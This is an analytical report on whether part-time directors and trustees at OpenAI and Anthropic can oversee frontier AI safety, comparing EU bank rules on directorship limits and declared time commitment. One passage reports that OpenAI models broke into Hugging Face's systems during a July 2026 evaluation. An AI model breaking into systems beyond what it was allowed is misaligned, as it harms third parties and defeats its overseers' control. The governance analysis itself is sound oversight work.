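# Whether part-time directors have enough time to oversee frontier AI companies

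## Who the part-time overseers are and what they are asked to do

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Each has a board of directors (OpenAI has two), and most of the directors have their main job elsewhere. One runs a drug company, another a bank, and another a university's machine-learning department. Anthropic also has a separate trust, whose trustees choose a majority of its directors. These outside directors and trustees are the people within the corporate structure whose job is to check the executives on safety, mostly part-time. The companies release new models every few weeks, and some of their serious incidents in 2026 began and ended within days.

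Bank supervisors have asked for years whether bank directors have enough time for the role. Asking the same question about AI companies requires knowing who the overseers are, what powers they hold, and what they would have to keep track of to use those powers well.

### Directors, executives and trustees

A company's board usually selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and that team hires and manages everyone else, as Anthropic explained when it announced its trust. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them.

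An executive director sits on the board and also holds a management job, as Sam Altman does at OpenAI and Dario and Daniela Amodei do at Anthropic. A non-executive director has no management job and usually works for the company part-time. Companies tend to prefer the word "independent", which is narrower because a non-executive may still have business ties to the company. Anthropic also has trustees, who elect directors but do not sit as the company's board and have no vote on most board decisions.

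Managers train the models, design the tests and write the release plans. Overseers ask whether the managers have found the main risks, whether the evidence supports their claims and, as a last resort, whether the company needs different managers. Companies can use part-time directors because checking work should take a fraction of the hours that doing it takes. That fraction grows when overseers have to approve individual decisions. A committee that must clear each new model has to work to the company's release schedule, while a board that reviews strategy can set its own.

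### OpenAI: a charity with a veto

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as stockholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace them at any time. It does so through special governance rights; its ordinary shareholding was only 26% when the Group reorganised in October 2025.

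Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the Group. The main exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer.

The SSC was much weaker at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, the company asked it to make recommendations to the full board, the first of them within 90 days. Altman was one of its leaders, and its members included five of the company's technical and policy experts, among them the chief scientist and the head of security. Altman left the committee later that year. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that by November 2025 Kolter led a panel of four, all of them directors. The committee had become more independent of management but no longer had the members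 who worked with the models every day.

Its present powers rest largely on a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities with assets in the state and who agreed in return not to object to the reorganisation. The terms that matter most here are these:

- The SSC oversees and reviews safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment" across OpenAI and the companies it controls.
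- A contract between the Foundation and the Group gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions in this area.
- The SSC can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- On safety and security, SSC members and Group directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests.
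- The SSC's chair may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and receives the information that the board regularly gets, plus anything further it gets on safety and security.
- The Group must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

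Kathy Jennings, Delaware's Attorney General, secured similar conditions, which she announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the Group's board, while California asked that "at least one current" director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the SSC. He is only an observer at the Group, so his appointment meets Delaware's wording. It may not meet California's, because "current" could mean a director who was already serving when OpenAI signed.

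Neither attorney general set a minimum number of hours or days for SSC members. California required annual training for directors who sit on both boards and arranged for members of another Foundation committee to be available to its officials twice a year.

It is unclear how broad the approval right is in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The coalition quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, where he recalled two formal requests to delay models, and "many other times" when the committee's questions or requests for data had the effect of a delay. He also testified to meeting no pushback. This is some evidence that the committee uses its powers and does more than receive reports, but the public has no dates or reasons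 for the delays and so cannot judge how deep the reviews went.

### Anthropic: a trust that picks directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) works mainly by appointing directors. It has up to five trustees, who may not own Anthropic shares. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect certain directors, at first one out of five. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, gave the trust's appointees a majority on a board of seven.

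The trust has less control over its board majority than it appears to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on the filing, explains the qualification. The trust alone elects three of the seven directors. It nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Stockholders elect the other three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' agreement, at least under the terms that Morley and his co-authors described.

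The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, their authority lies in filling seats on the board. Trustees who disliked a release would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and hope the new ones acted in time.

The board's own safety and risk committee is closer to the models. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL, a Utah broadcaster that carried Reuters' report on the filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the committee's role as helping to oversee model safety and security, which is much vaguer than the SSC's right to halt a release. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment,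 and the development or release plan based on it, is adequate.

Sharma points to one important exception. Anthropic's board and trust must both explicitly approve its Risk Report when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. This is quite different work for the trustees from choosing directors, because they have to read a technical assessment and judge a claim about what competitors are doing, which can change from month to month.

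### What the overseers have to follow

A *training run* is the process that produces a model. Computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. In later stages the model attempts tasks, and successful attempts shape its behaviour. A large run can last for months. An overseer might be concerned with whether to start or resume a run, how closely to monitor the model, and what the model can reach on the company's network. In August 2026, OpenAI restarted its largest training run after slowing training because of a security incident.

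An *evaluation* is a test of a model. Some evaluations measure what it can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Others measure how it behaves, such as whether it stays within the limits its operators set. Companies compare the results with thresholds in their safety policies, and crossing a threshold should lead to stronger safeguards. If a model scores low, an overseer can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacks the ability or the test was poor.

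A *deployment decision* determines who may use a model, for what, and with which safeguards. The most visible case is public release. Sharma recounts from Anthropic's filing that assessments may lead the company to delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Deployment can also be internal: staff may use a model to write code or do research well before customers get it, and at that stage it may have access to the company's own systems.

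The difference between internal use and release affects how an overseer needs to spend its time. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved no public release, so a committee that does most of its reading in the days before a launch would have come to it too late. The SSC's mandate covers development as well as deployment, so it has the authority to look earlier. But the only power to stop work that California and Delaware spell out concerns releases. Whether the SSC could halt a training run or withdraw a model from internal use presumably depends on the contract behind its approval right.

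### The duty that Delaware law imposes

OpenAI's two entities and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, so their directors owe the duties of care and loyalty that Delaware's courts have developed. Their oversight duties come from two cases.

In *Caremark* (1996), stockholders sued the directors of a health-care company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. In approving a settlement, the Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system capable of bringing serious problems to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted that reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. It held that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by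 ignoring its warnings. The court treated such a failure as bad faith, and therefore a breach of the duty of loyalty. The bank's directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked.

The courts deliberately set this bar low. The duty is to act in good faith, and it sets no number of hours. A director who attends a handful of meetings a year, makes sure a reporting system exists and responds to its warnings has probably met it, even if that isn't enough time to follow a frontier AI company properly. The cases also concern corporations, whereas Anthropic's trustees get their obligations from a trust agreement, which requires them to use their powers to ensure that the company balances profit against its public purpose.

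### Short of time, of information, or of expertise

Critics of part-time oversight often run together three complaints which call for different remedies.

A director is short of time when she has the relevant documents and could understand them, but cannot read them all before the decision is due. More hours would solve this, whether they came from fewer outside jobs, more committee members or a slower release schedule.

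More hours would do little for a director who has not been told about the problem. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the Hugging Face attack. Management therefore could not have told any director during that week. Earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required. The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about this. Under the memorandum, the SSC's chair has a right to information that the Group's board receives, which excludes any warning that never reaches the board. Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, with exceptions such as customer confidentiality, but this right is most useful when they already suspect a problem.

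OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors shows that people can have plenty of time to examine a company and still lack information. In November 2026 the company gave four research organisations access to some of its internal material. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Nobody has yet measured the hours, but a committee of people with other jobs could hardly match that plan, and the assessors are also specialists. Even so, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.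 OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Directors also differ in expertise, which affects what they can judge but not how much time they have. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience prepares him well to judge risky products under regulation, but it is not enough on its own for him to judge whether a test for deceptive behaviour in a language model is any good. Kolter and Christiano can judge that directly, and Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave supplying expertise as one of his reasons for accepting the seat.

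The shortages interact, so counting hours alone would be misleading. A specialist gets through an evaluation report faster than a lawyer does, and an assistant who has read all the logs can point a director to the four pages that matter. When reporting is bad, a director has to spend time finding out what happened. Whether part-time overseers have enough time therefore depends both on their hours and on how much their expertise, information and staff help them do in each hour. Staff can read, test and advise, but only the members of the SSC can exercise its power to hold back a model, and they need enough time of their own to know when their advisers are wrong.

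## How bank supervisors limit directorships and test a director's time

Bank supervisors in the European Union check a director's time in two ways. They count the boards she sits on, which must not exceed a legal maximum, and they judge whether she has enough days in the year for the particular role and all her other commitments. Supervisors can raise doubts about a candidate's time even when she is well within the maximum.

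Both checks rest on Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a 2013 EU law. Two EU agencies, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), publish joint guidelines on how to apply it. For the largest banks in the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether each proposed director is suitable. The law was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to the background chapter of the *Draft Joint ESMA and EBA Guidelines on the assessment of the suitability* (2026), weak challenge from non-executive directors had contributed to excessive risk-taking, and some banks failed as a result.

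### Counting the seats

Under Article 91, a director of a significant bank may hold one of two combinations of seats:

- one executive directorship and two non-executive directorships, or
- four non-executive directorships.

The seat at the bank counts towards the total. A chief executive who sits on her own company's board and joins a bank's board as a non-executive therefore has one seat left, while someone with no executive role can hold three others besides the bank. National law determines which banks are significant enough for the limit to apply. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) acknowledges that countries differ on this and on what counts as a directorship, so similar candidates can get different results. Directors of smaller banks have no maximum but must still have enough time.

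The number that supervisors compare with the limit can be much lower than the number of boards. *Privileged counting* treats several related directorships as one. It applies to:

- seats within the same corporate group;
- seats at banks in the same institutional protection scheme, an arrangement under which member banks support one another financially;
- seats at companies in which the bank has a qualifying holding, which usually means at least 10% of the capital or votes.

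Seats within a group count as one directorship, and seats in companies where the group has qualifying holdings count as another. In an ECB example, one person sits on the boards of a parent company, two of its subsidiaries and two companies in which the group has qualifying holdings, and these five seats count as two directorships. If any seat within the group is executive, the whole group counts as an executive directorship. Unpaid seats count too.

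Seats at organisations without predominantly commercial aims, such as charities, churches, trade unions, chambers of commerce and non-profit sports associations, do not count towards the limit. A seat at a company that only manages the director's private wealth is also exempt, provided that she does not have to run it from day to day. If an organisation does some business, the supervisor has to decide whether that business predominates. The OpenAI Foundation would be hard to classify, because it is a charity that controls a very large company.

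A supervisor may also authorise one more non-executive directorship, which raises the maximum to five non-executive seats, or to one executive and three non-executive seats.

### One candidate, nine boards

Elena Varga, an invented candidate, is about to join the board of a significant bank and chair its risk committee. The table lists every position she would then hold and the days a year she declares for each.

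| Position | Days declared | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: non-executive director, chair of the risk committee | 24 | One seat for the whole group |
| The bank's leasing subsidiary: non-executive director | 12 | Covered by the group's seat |
| The bank's insurance subsidiary: non-executive director | 14 | Covered by the group's seat |
| Payments company, 15% owned by the bank: non-executive director | 18 | One seat |
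| Engineering company: non-executive director, chair of the audit committee | 40 | One seat |
| Retail chain: non-executive chair | 70 | One seat |
| Hospital charity: chair | 35 | None |
| Non-profit university: council member | 12 | None |
| Family investment company: director | 5 | None |
| **Total** | **230** | **Four non-executive seats** |

Varga would sit on nine boards and comply with Article 91, but she would be at its limit. If she also ran the leasing subsidiary, her seats in the bank's group would count as one executive directorship. She would then hold one executive and three non-executive directorships, one more than Article 91 allows unless the supervisor authorises it.

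The count is a poor guide to how she could free up time. Leaving the hospital charity would save her 35 days without changing the count, whereas leaving the payments company would lower the count to three but save only 18 days.

### Testing the time

Article 91 also requires every member of a bank's board to commit sufficient time to the role, but neither the article nor the joint guidelines set a minimum number of days. The bank must make the first assessment. Under the guidelines, it must record how much time it expects each board position to take, including induction and training, and tell the candidate. It then considers the candidate's other directorships, including those on charity boards, which take up time even though they do not count towards the limit. It also considers committee work, the number of meetings, travel, any political or professional activities outside the bank, and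 meetings with supervisors outside the board's calendar.

After appointing directors, the bank should monitor whether they actually commit the time, using attendance, preparation and active involvement in meetings as indicators. A director who takes on another job may need a fresh assessment. The bank should also consider what happens when one director is absent for a long period and the others have to cover the work.

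For a bank it supervises directly, the ECB asks for a file listing all the candidate's positions, the expected time for each, the number of meetings, and any duties on committees or as chair. The file must also confirm that the candidate has left time for continued learning and unusually busy periods. The ECB then assesses the candidate's time in two steps.

In the first step, which the ECB calls the standard assessment, supervisors look for reasons to doubt the number of days a candidate has declared. They compare it with figures from similar banks, from colleagues on the same board, and from any earlier application by the candidate. Warning signs include a poor attendance record and a chair who declares less time than an ordinary director. Supervisors also look more closely when a candidate benefits from the charity exemption or privileged counting. Privileged counting treats related seats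 as one, but the ECB does not assume that the extra seats take no time.

If doubts remain, supervisors make a detailed assessment of the bank, the position and the person. A large bank, or one absorbing an acquisition or carrying out a recovery plan, will need more of a director's time than a small bank with a single line of business. Chairing a committee adds work, while sitting on the boards of several similar subsidiaries can save some, because much of the reading overlaps. Long experience in the sector may reduce the time a director needs. If a newcomer needs training, the ECB deducts the training days from the time she has offered for the role, particularly in her first year.

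For companies whose incidents develop within days, the most important part of the test is whether directors have time in reserve for crises. Directors must be able to do their work during a takeover, a restructuring or a crisis, when it may take many more days than usual. A director with only enough time for a normal year does not meet that requirement.

### How Varga fails

A supervisor would have doubts about Varga's file at the first step. Suppose the bank's board meets ten times a year and its risk committee eight times. If each meeting takes a day and requires a day of reading, she needs 36 days, not counting travel, training or visits to the business, but she has declared only 24. If the other committee chairs have each declared about 45 days, the bank would have to explain why she needs only about half as many.

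Her total commitment of 230 days is also a problem, because a year has only about 225 working days after weekends, public holidays and five weeks of leave. She could make up a few days at weekends, but she has no time in reserve. A hostile bid for the retail chain she chairs would take time from the bank, perhaps in the same month as a crisis at the bank.

The supervisor would not automatically reject her for any of this. The bank could argue that her work at its subsidiaries already covers much of what she needs to know. She could also leave the retail chain, which would free 70 days. If she then raised her commitment to the bank to 45 days, her total would be 181 days, leaving her more than 40 working days in reserve.

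The test's weakness is that nearly all of these numbers are declared. Varga could write 45 instead of 24 without changing her diary. Comparisons with colleagues and earlier applications help catch implausible figures but are much less useful for catching plausible false ones. Attendance can be measured, but a director may attend every meeting without having read the papers. The ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the EU's system of joint bank supervision) warns that declarations may not fully reflect the time directors actually spend. It uses the declared figures, which average 28 days a year, as benchmarks, not as evidence of how much time is enough.

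### What the ECB does about doubts

The ECB can ask for more information, interview the candidate, refuse her or approve her with what it calls *ancillary provisions*. These include conditions, obligations and recommendations. If the ECB sets a condition, such as giving up another post, the candidate is suitable only if it is met. An obligation requires the bank to act, for example by reporting back on the director's time, while a recommendation is not binding.

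In 2018 the ECB imposed at least one such measure about time commitment for about one in five of the non-executive directors it assessed. The directorship limit had applied since 2014, so presumably most of these directors complied with it and the ECB's doubts came from the second check. The measures included recommendations, and the ECB gives no breakdown by type, so the figure does not mean that one in five was unsuitable.

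The problem may have become less common since 2018, but the published figures are not enough to establish by how much. In 2024, measures about time made up less than 10% of all the ancillary provisions that the ECB imposed. This is not comparable with the 2018 figure, which is a share of directors rather than of measures. The share of measures about time could fall simply because the ECB imposed more measures about something else, such as experience.

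The ECB sees a positive trend, partly because directors now declare more days than in its 2019 report, but it still finds a "non-negligible share" who declare minimal engagement. Its most frequent concerns, all present in Varga's file, are that directors hold too many positions, commit too many days overall, and leave too few for the bank.

### The proposed revision of the guidelines

The EBA and ESMA are revising their guidelines, mainly because the EU amended the directive in 2024. The EBA (2026) opened a consultation on 25 February and highlighted changes on matters such as money laundering, branches of foreign banks and the heads of banks' control functions. The draft would change little about directors' time. In a version marked up against the 2021 text, the chapters on time commitment and on counting directorships keep the same paragraphs in the same order, and most of the edits replace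 "institution" with "entity" or "his or her" with "their".

Under the existing guidelines, banks should consider benchmarks for time, including those the EBA provides. The draft by the EBA and ESMA also mentions benchmarks from supervisors, a small edit with some substance because it would cover the ECB's figures. The draft does not introduce a minimum number of days or require banks to measure hours.

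The paperwork would change more, because the EBA proposed binding standards, alongside the guidelines, for the files that large institutions submit. *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*, by the lawyers Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann, lists the required contents of the time assessment: the minimum annual time for the role, every directorship (including those under privileged counting), the size of each company, committee duties, meetings for each position, and the time that other activities take. This is close to what the ECB already requests, but it would apply across the EU. In countries where supervisors assess directors only after they start, large banks would also have to apply at least 30 working days before a new executive director or board chair takes office. Supervisors could then raise concerns about a candidate's other commitments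 while the candidate can still turn the job down.

The revision is not final. The consultation closed on 25 May 2026 with 17 published responses (EBA, 2026), and the target for publishing the final version is the end of February 2027, according to the slides for the EBA's *Public Hearing* (2026). Huertas and colleagues expected the guidelines to take effect by the end of 2026, which that target rules out. The EBA marks the 2021 guidelines as in force, and they will apply until the new ones replace them. The revision is easy to confuse with the EBA's guidelines on internal governance, which the EBA finished in November 2026 and which cover matters such as written statements of each manager's duties. The law firm A&O Shearman describes those guidelines in *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026).

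### Britain, the United States and investors

After the financial crisis, the British government asked Sir David Walker, a banker and former regulator, to review how the country's banks were governed. His final report, in November 2009, recommended that several of the non-executive directors on a major bank's board should expect to give at least 30 to 36 days a year, and that their letters of appointment should state this. He thought the chair should probably give around two-thirds of a working week, with the bank taking priority over other business commitments in an emergency. He acknowledged that the time commitment would stop some directors from keeping or accepting other seats, but he did not propose a limit on the number of seats. He also wanted directors to have dedicated support.

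Walker therefore recommended a minimum number of days but no maximum number of seats, and the EU later did the reverse. He based his figures on a judgement of what the work required, not on measured hours. Their advantage is that a shareholder can see in the letter of appointment what the director promised. Britain also adopted the EU's limits while it was a member state, and its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, kept them in its rulebook after Brexit.

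The United States has no general legal limit on how many boards a person may sit on. Federal laws stop people from serving on the boards of certain competing companies or banks at the same time, but these laws exist to protect competition. The New York Stock Exchange has a narrow rule that is closer to a time test. If a member of a listed company's audit committee serves on the audit committees of more than three public companies, the board must decide whether she can still do the work properly and disclose its decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors are therefore not subject to any American equivalent of Article 91.

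Investors partly fill this gap with their votes. The two largest proxy advisers, which recommend how shareholders should vote, are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Both publish limits on directorships and review them each year. In their US guidelines for 2025, both generally opposed directors who sat on more than five public company boards. ISS allowed a public company's chief executive two outside boards, while Glass Lewis generally allowed a serving executive only one. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, limited non-executives to four boards in total. These limits don't cover seats at charities and private firms. Exceeding them is legal, but a director who does so risks losing votes.

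### Objections to the limits and the test

The simplest objection to the limit is that counting directorships is crude. Article 91 gives the same weight to chairing an international retailer as to attending four meetings a year at a small manufacturer. It also ignores jobs that are not directorships, so a law partner or a professor who runs a department may work full-time and still have her whole allowance of seats. The ECB accepts that compliance with the limit is not always enough, and it relies on the second check to catch people who are too busy for other reasons. But the second check doesn't help someone who has plenty of time and exceeds the limit with five small commercial boards, unless the supervisor authorises the extra seat.

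Critics also complain that a count ignores how roles relate to each other, since a director of a parent bank already knows much of what she needs for its subsidiaries. The law addresses this through privileged counting, which is arguably too generous because it treats a director with twelve seats in one group the same as a director with two. In the ECB's sample of 4,200 assessments between 2022 and early 2025, 4.2% of non-executive directors held between 11 and 15 directorships of all kinds and 1.3% held more than 15. At a significant bank, holding that many is lawful only with privileged counting or the exemption for non-commercial bodies. The time-commitment test partly offsets this generosity, since supervisors ask how many days a director will spend on each subsidiary and expect an explanation of any time savings.

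A limit might also shrink the pool of candidates, because the most experienced people tend to receive the most invitations. When the ECB consulted on its guide in 2021, some respondents asked for a transition period of at least a year, partly so that banks could find suitable people. The ECB refused, explaining in its *Feedback statement* (2021) that the guide described existing practice and added no new requirements. Its later data suggest that the limit affects a minority, as more than 80% of non-executive directors held between one and five directorships, including those that don't count toward the limit. But the sample contains only people whom banks put forward, so it excludes anyone who declined a seat or was passed over because of the limit.

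Banks have objected more to the detail of the test than to its purpose. In its response to the 2026 consultation, the European Banking Federation (EBF) supported high standards on time commitment. The European Association of Co-operative Banks, in EACB (2021), called the ECB's guide "very prescriptive". Respondents to the consultation on that guide said it went into too much detail in several parts, including time commitment, and feared this would make decisions less predictable. The ECB answered that incomplete applications were a major cause of delay, and that banks could prepare better ones if they knew what supervisors look for. It grouped the comments on the guide into 121 points, 11 of them about time commitment, and changed the text in response to nine of the 121.

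The ECB's replies are in some tension. It defends the guide as a way to make decisions predictable, but it insists on judging each case individually and will not say how many days are enough. Banks could plan more easily around a fixed minimum, but candidates could simply declare that number. The ECB's approach requires supervisors who have seen enough applications to recognise an odd one, which the ECB can do because it receives thousands of declarations from hundreds of banks. Anyone applying the same test to frontier AI developers would have only a handful of boards to compare.

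## How many days directors say they work

Non-executive directors at the banking groups that the ECB supervises directly say the role takes 28 days a year, on average. Directors of listed companies in the United States and Britain say theirs takes roughly 240 to 360 hours, or 30 to 45 eight-hour days. None of these figures comes from timing the work. Most were declared in applications to a supervisor or in survey answers, and the British figure is an estimate by people who attended a webinar.

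### What bank directors declare

The bank figure comes from benchmarking the ECB published in February 2026. It covers 4,200 assessments of proposed directors between early 2022 and early 2025, including 461 for board chairs. The seats were at 692 entities, including subsidiaries, in all 114 groups. The ECB's 2019 report covered only 586 assessments from 2018, at 256 entities in 74 groups.

| Declared average | 2019 report | 2026 report |
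|---|---|---|
| Days a year at the bank: non-executive directors | 22.2 | 28 |
| Days a year at the bank: chairs | 41.6 | 56.9 or 64.2 |
| Days per board meeting: non-executive directors | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Days per board meeting: chairs | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Directorships of all kinds: non-executive directors | 3.9 | 4 |
| Directorships of all kinds: chairs | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Days a year in all positions: non-executive directors | 173 | 195.5 |
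| Days a year in all positions: chairs | 192 | 199.7 |

The ECB calculates days per board meeting by dividing the total days a director declares for the bank by the number of full board meetings. A director who declares 31 days and has eight board meetings is close to the average of 3.9 days per meeting. That time has to cover reading the papers, travelling and attending, plus a share of the year's committee work and training. In the 2019 sample, 37% of non-executive directors declared less than two days per meeting, which leaves little time for anything beyond the meeting and its papers.

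The average director declares 195.5 days of work a year across all her positions, about a seventh of them for the bank. A year has about 225 working days, so she has about 30 spare days for a crisis at any of these positions. Many directors have no spare days. In the 2019 sample, about a quarter declared more than 240 days in total, in several cases because they also had an executive or other full-time job.

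### Size, committees and business model

Directors of bigger banks declare much more time. In the ECB's 2026 figures, non-executive directors average 30.3 days a year at entities with assets below €2 billion and 52.7 days, or about a day a week, at those above €100 billion. The gap is wider for chairs, who averaged 27 days at the smallest entities and 93.9 at the largest in the 2019 report. The ECB described the chair's role at large and complex banks as "relatively close to a full-time position", although 94 days is well under half a working year.

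Committee seats also add time. In 2019, directors with no committee seat declared 15.7 days on average, and those with one declared about 30. Which committee they sat on made little difference, and even the chairs of audit and risk committees declared only 33.8 days. The 2026 data show the same pattern, except that members of risk and audit committees now declare slightly more than members of other committees.

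The third factor is the bank's business model. In 2019, directors of a group's top company declared 13.2 days if the group mainly held or managed clients' assets, and 49.3 days if it was a universal bank important to the global financial system. The ECB has since changed its categories, but it still finds that more complex businesses take more of a director's time.

These three factors overlap, but the ECB examines them one at a time. Large banks tend to have more complicated businesses and more committee work, so the extra 15 days associated with a committee seat in 2019 may partly reflect the size of the bank. A company therefore cannot use these averages to work out how many days to add for each new committee.

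### Figures that do not fit together

The ECB's 2026 report gives the average for chairs as 64.2 days and, in the next sentence, as 56.9, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is safer for tracking change because it matches the 15-day increase that the ECB reports since 2019. It is unclear which figure better describes chairs today.

The overall average of 28 days is even harder to explain, because it is lower than the averages at both the smallest entities (30.3) and the largest (52.7). Directors of medium-sized banks would have to declare much less time than directors of the smallest ones, which would contradict the ECB's finding that time rises with size. The growth figures are also hard to reconcile. Since 2019, average time rose by 26% overall, but it rose by 41% at the largest entities and more than doubled at the smallest (though the 2019 report set the threshold for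 the smallest at €3 billion, not €2 billion). This may be because the averages come from different subsets of the data. The ECB filtered the dataset separately for each chart, so an application with a missing entry could have counted towards one average and not another.

The range is also suspicious. According to the ECB, non-executive directors declared between 10 and 60 days. The 2019 sample was about a seventh of the size, yet its range was wider, from 2 to 116 days. If the maximum were 60, an average of 52.7 at the largest banks would mean that nearly everyone there declared close to 60 days. The 2026 report also mentions a director with 34 days per board meeting, which would be possible under that maximum only if the board met once a year. The ECB probably left extreme values out of the range, although it labels the ends as the minimum and maximum.

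Despite these problems, the broad pattern holds, since both reports show directors spending far more time on large banks than on small ones. But the 28-day average is approximate and combines small subsidiaries with some of the largest banks in Europe, so 52.7 days is the better comparison for a large and complicated company.

### Company directors in the United States and Britain

In a survey by Spencer Stuart (2024), a firm that recruits directors, 751 American directors reported how many hours a year they spent on board work, including meetings, preparation, travel, and contact with managers and other directors between meetings. Directors of public companies averaged 242 hours and directors of private companies 148. The lower figure is a poor guide to OpenAI, which is still private, because most private companies are far smaller and simpler. Reported hours also rise with company size outside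 banking. *Non-Employee Director Pay Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes a survey in which respondents reported the longest hours at companies with revenue of $3 billion or more and the shortest at those below $500 million.

A survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, produced a higher figure. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that the time independent directors spend on the role rose over a decade from less than 250 hours a year to more than 300. It gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question.

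British surveys tend to measure directors' time in days. Deloitte's *Non-executive director fees* (2023) draws on polls at its webinars in April and June 2023, in which respondents estimated the time commitment per company on UK listed boards. Of the respondents, 45% chose 35 to 45 days, 27% chose 30, 8% chose 24 or fewer, and about a fifth chose 50 or more. Deloitte estimates 45 to 50 days for directors who chair a committee.

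The table converts all of these to hours, counting a day as eight hours. That may overstate the figures given in days, since a director might count a short video call and an hour of reading as a day.

| Source and period | Who supplied the figure | What it covers | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, 2022–25 | Candidates for bank boards and their banks | Declared time at one bank, all sizes | 224 |
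| ECB, 2022–25 | The same, at entities above €100 billion | Declared time at one bank | 422 |
| Sikora, 2025 | US independent directors, number not given | Declared annual time commitment | More than 300 |
| Spencer Stuart, 2024 | About 460 US public company directors | Declared hours of board work | 242 |
| Spencer Stuart, 2023 | US public company directors, from a follow-up survey with 95 replies | Declared hours on their most complex board | 321 |
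| Deloitte, 2023 | Webinar audience, number not given | Estimated time per UK listed company | 280–360 |

Directors of the largest banks declare more time than any of the company surveys found, but the comparison is rough. Candidates for bank boards usually declare the time they expect to give, while survey respondents recall time already spent. Spencer Stuart's 2024 summary also doesn't make clear whether directors with several seats reported their hours for one board or for all of them.

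Almost every source reports that directors' workload has grown. In the United States, an NACD commission reported that the average rose from 100 hours a year in 1995 to 200 in 2005, and NACD (2014) put it at 278, based on a survey of more than 1,000 directors. In Britain, the accountancy firm PwC found 15 days a year in 2003 and 20 in 2007, according to Personnel Today's *Non-executive director pay rises slow down for third consecutive year*. Deloitte puts the typical range at 22 to 36 days in 2013, compared with 35 to 45 in 2023.

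More recent surveys also suggest that directors are spending more time on the role. Korn Ferry (2026), a recruitment and pay consultancy, surveyed more than 200 non-executives in the UK and Ireland, and 80% said that the time required had risen over the past five years. In America, *Boards Shift Their Focus to Execution* (van der Oord and Sikora, 2025) reports that more than 45% of boards in an NACD survey were talking more between meetings, and 44% were spending more time with senior managers. Neither source gives the number of hours. NACD (2026), which drew 192 responses, focused on strategy, risk and staffing.

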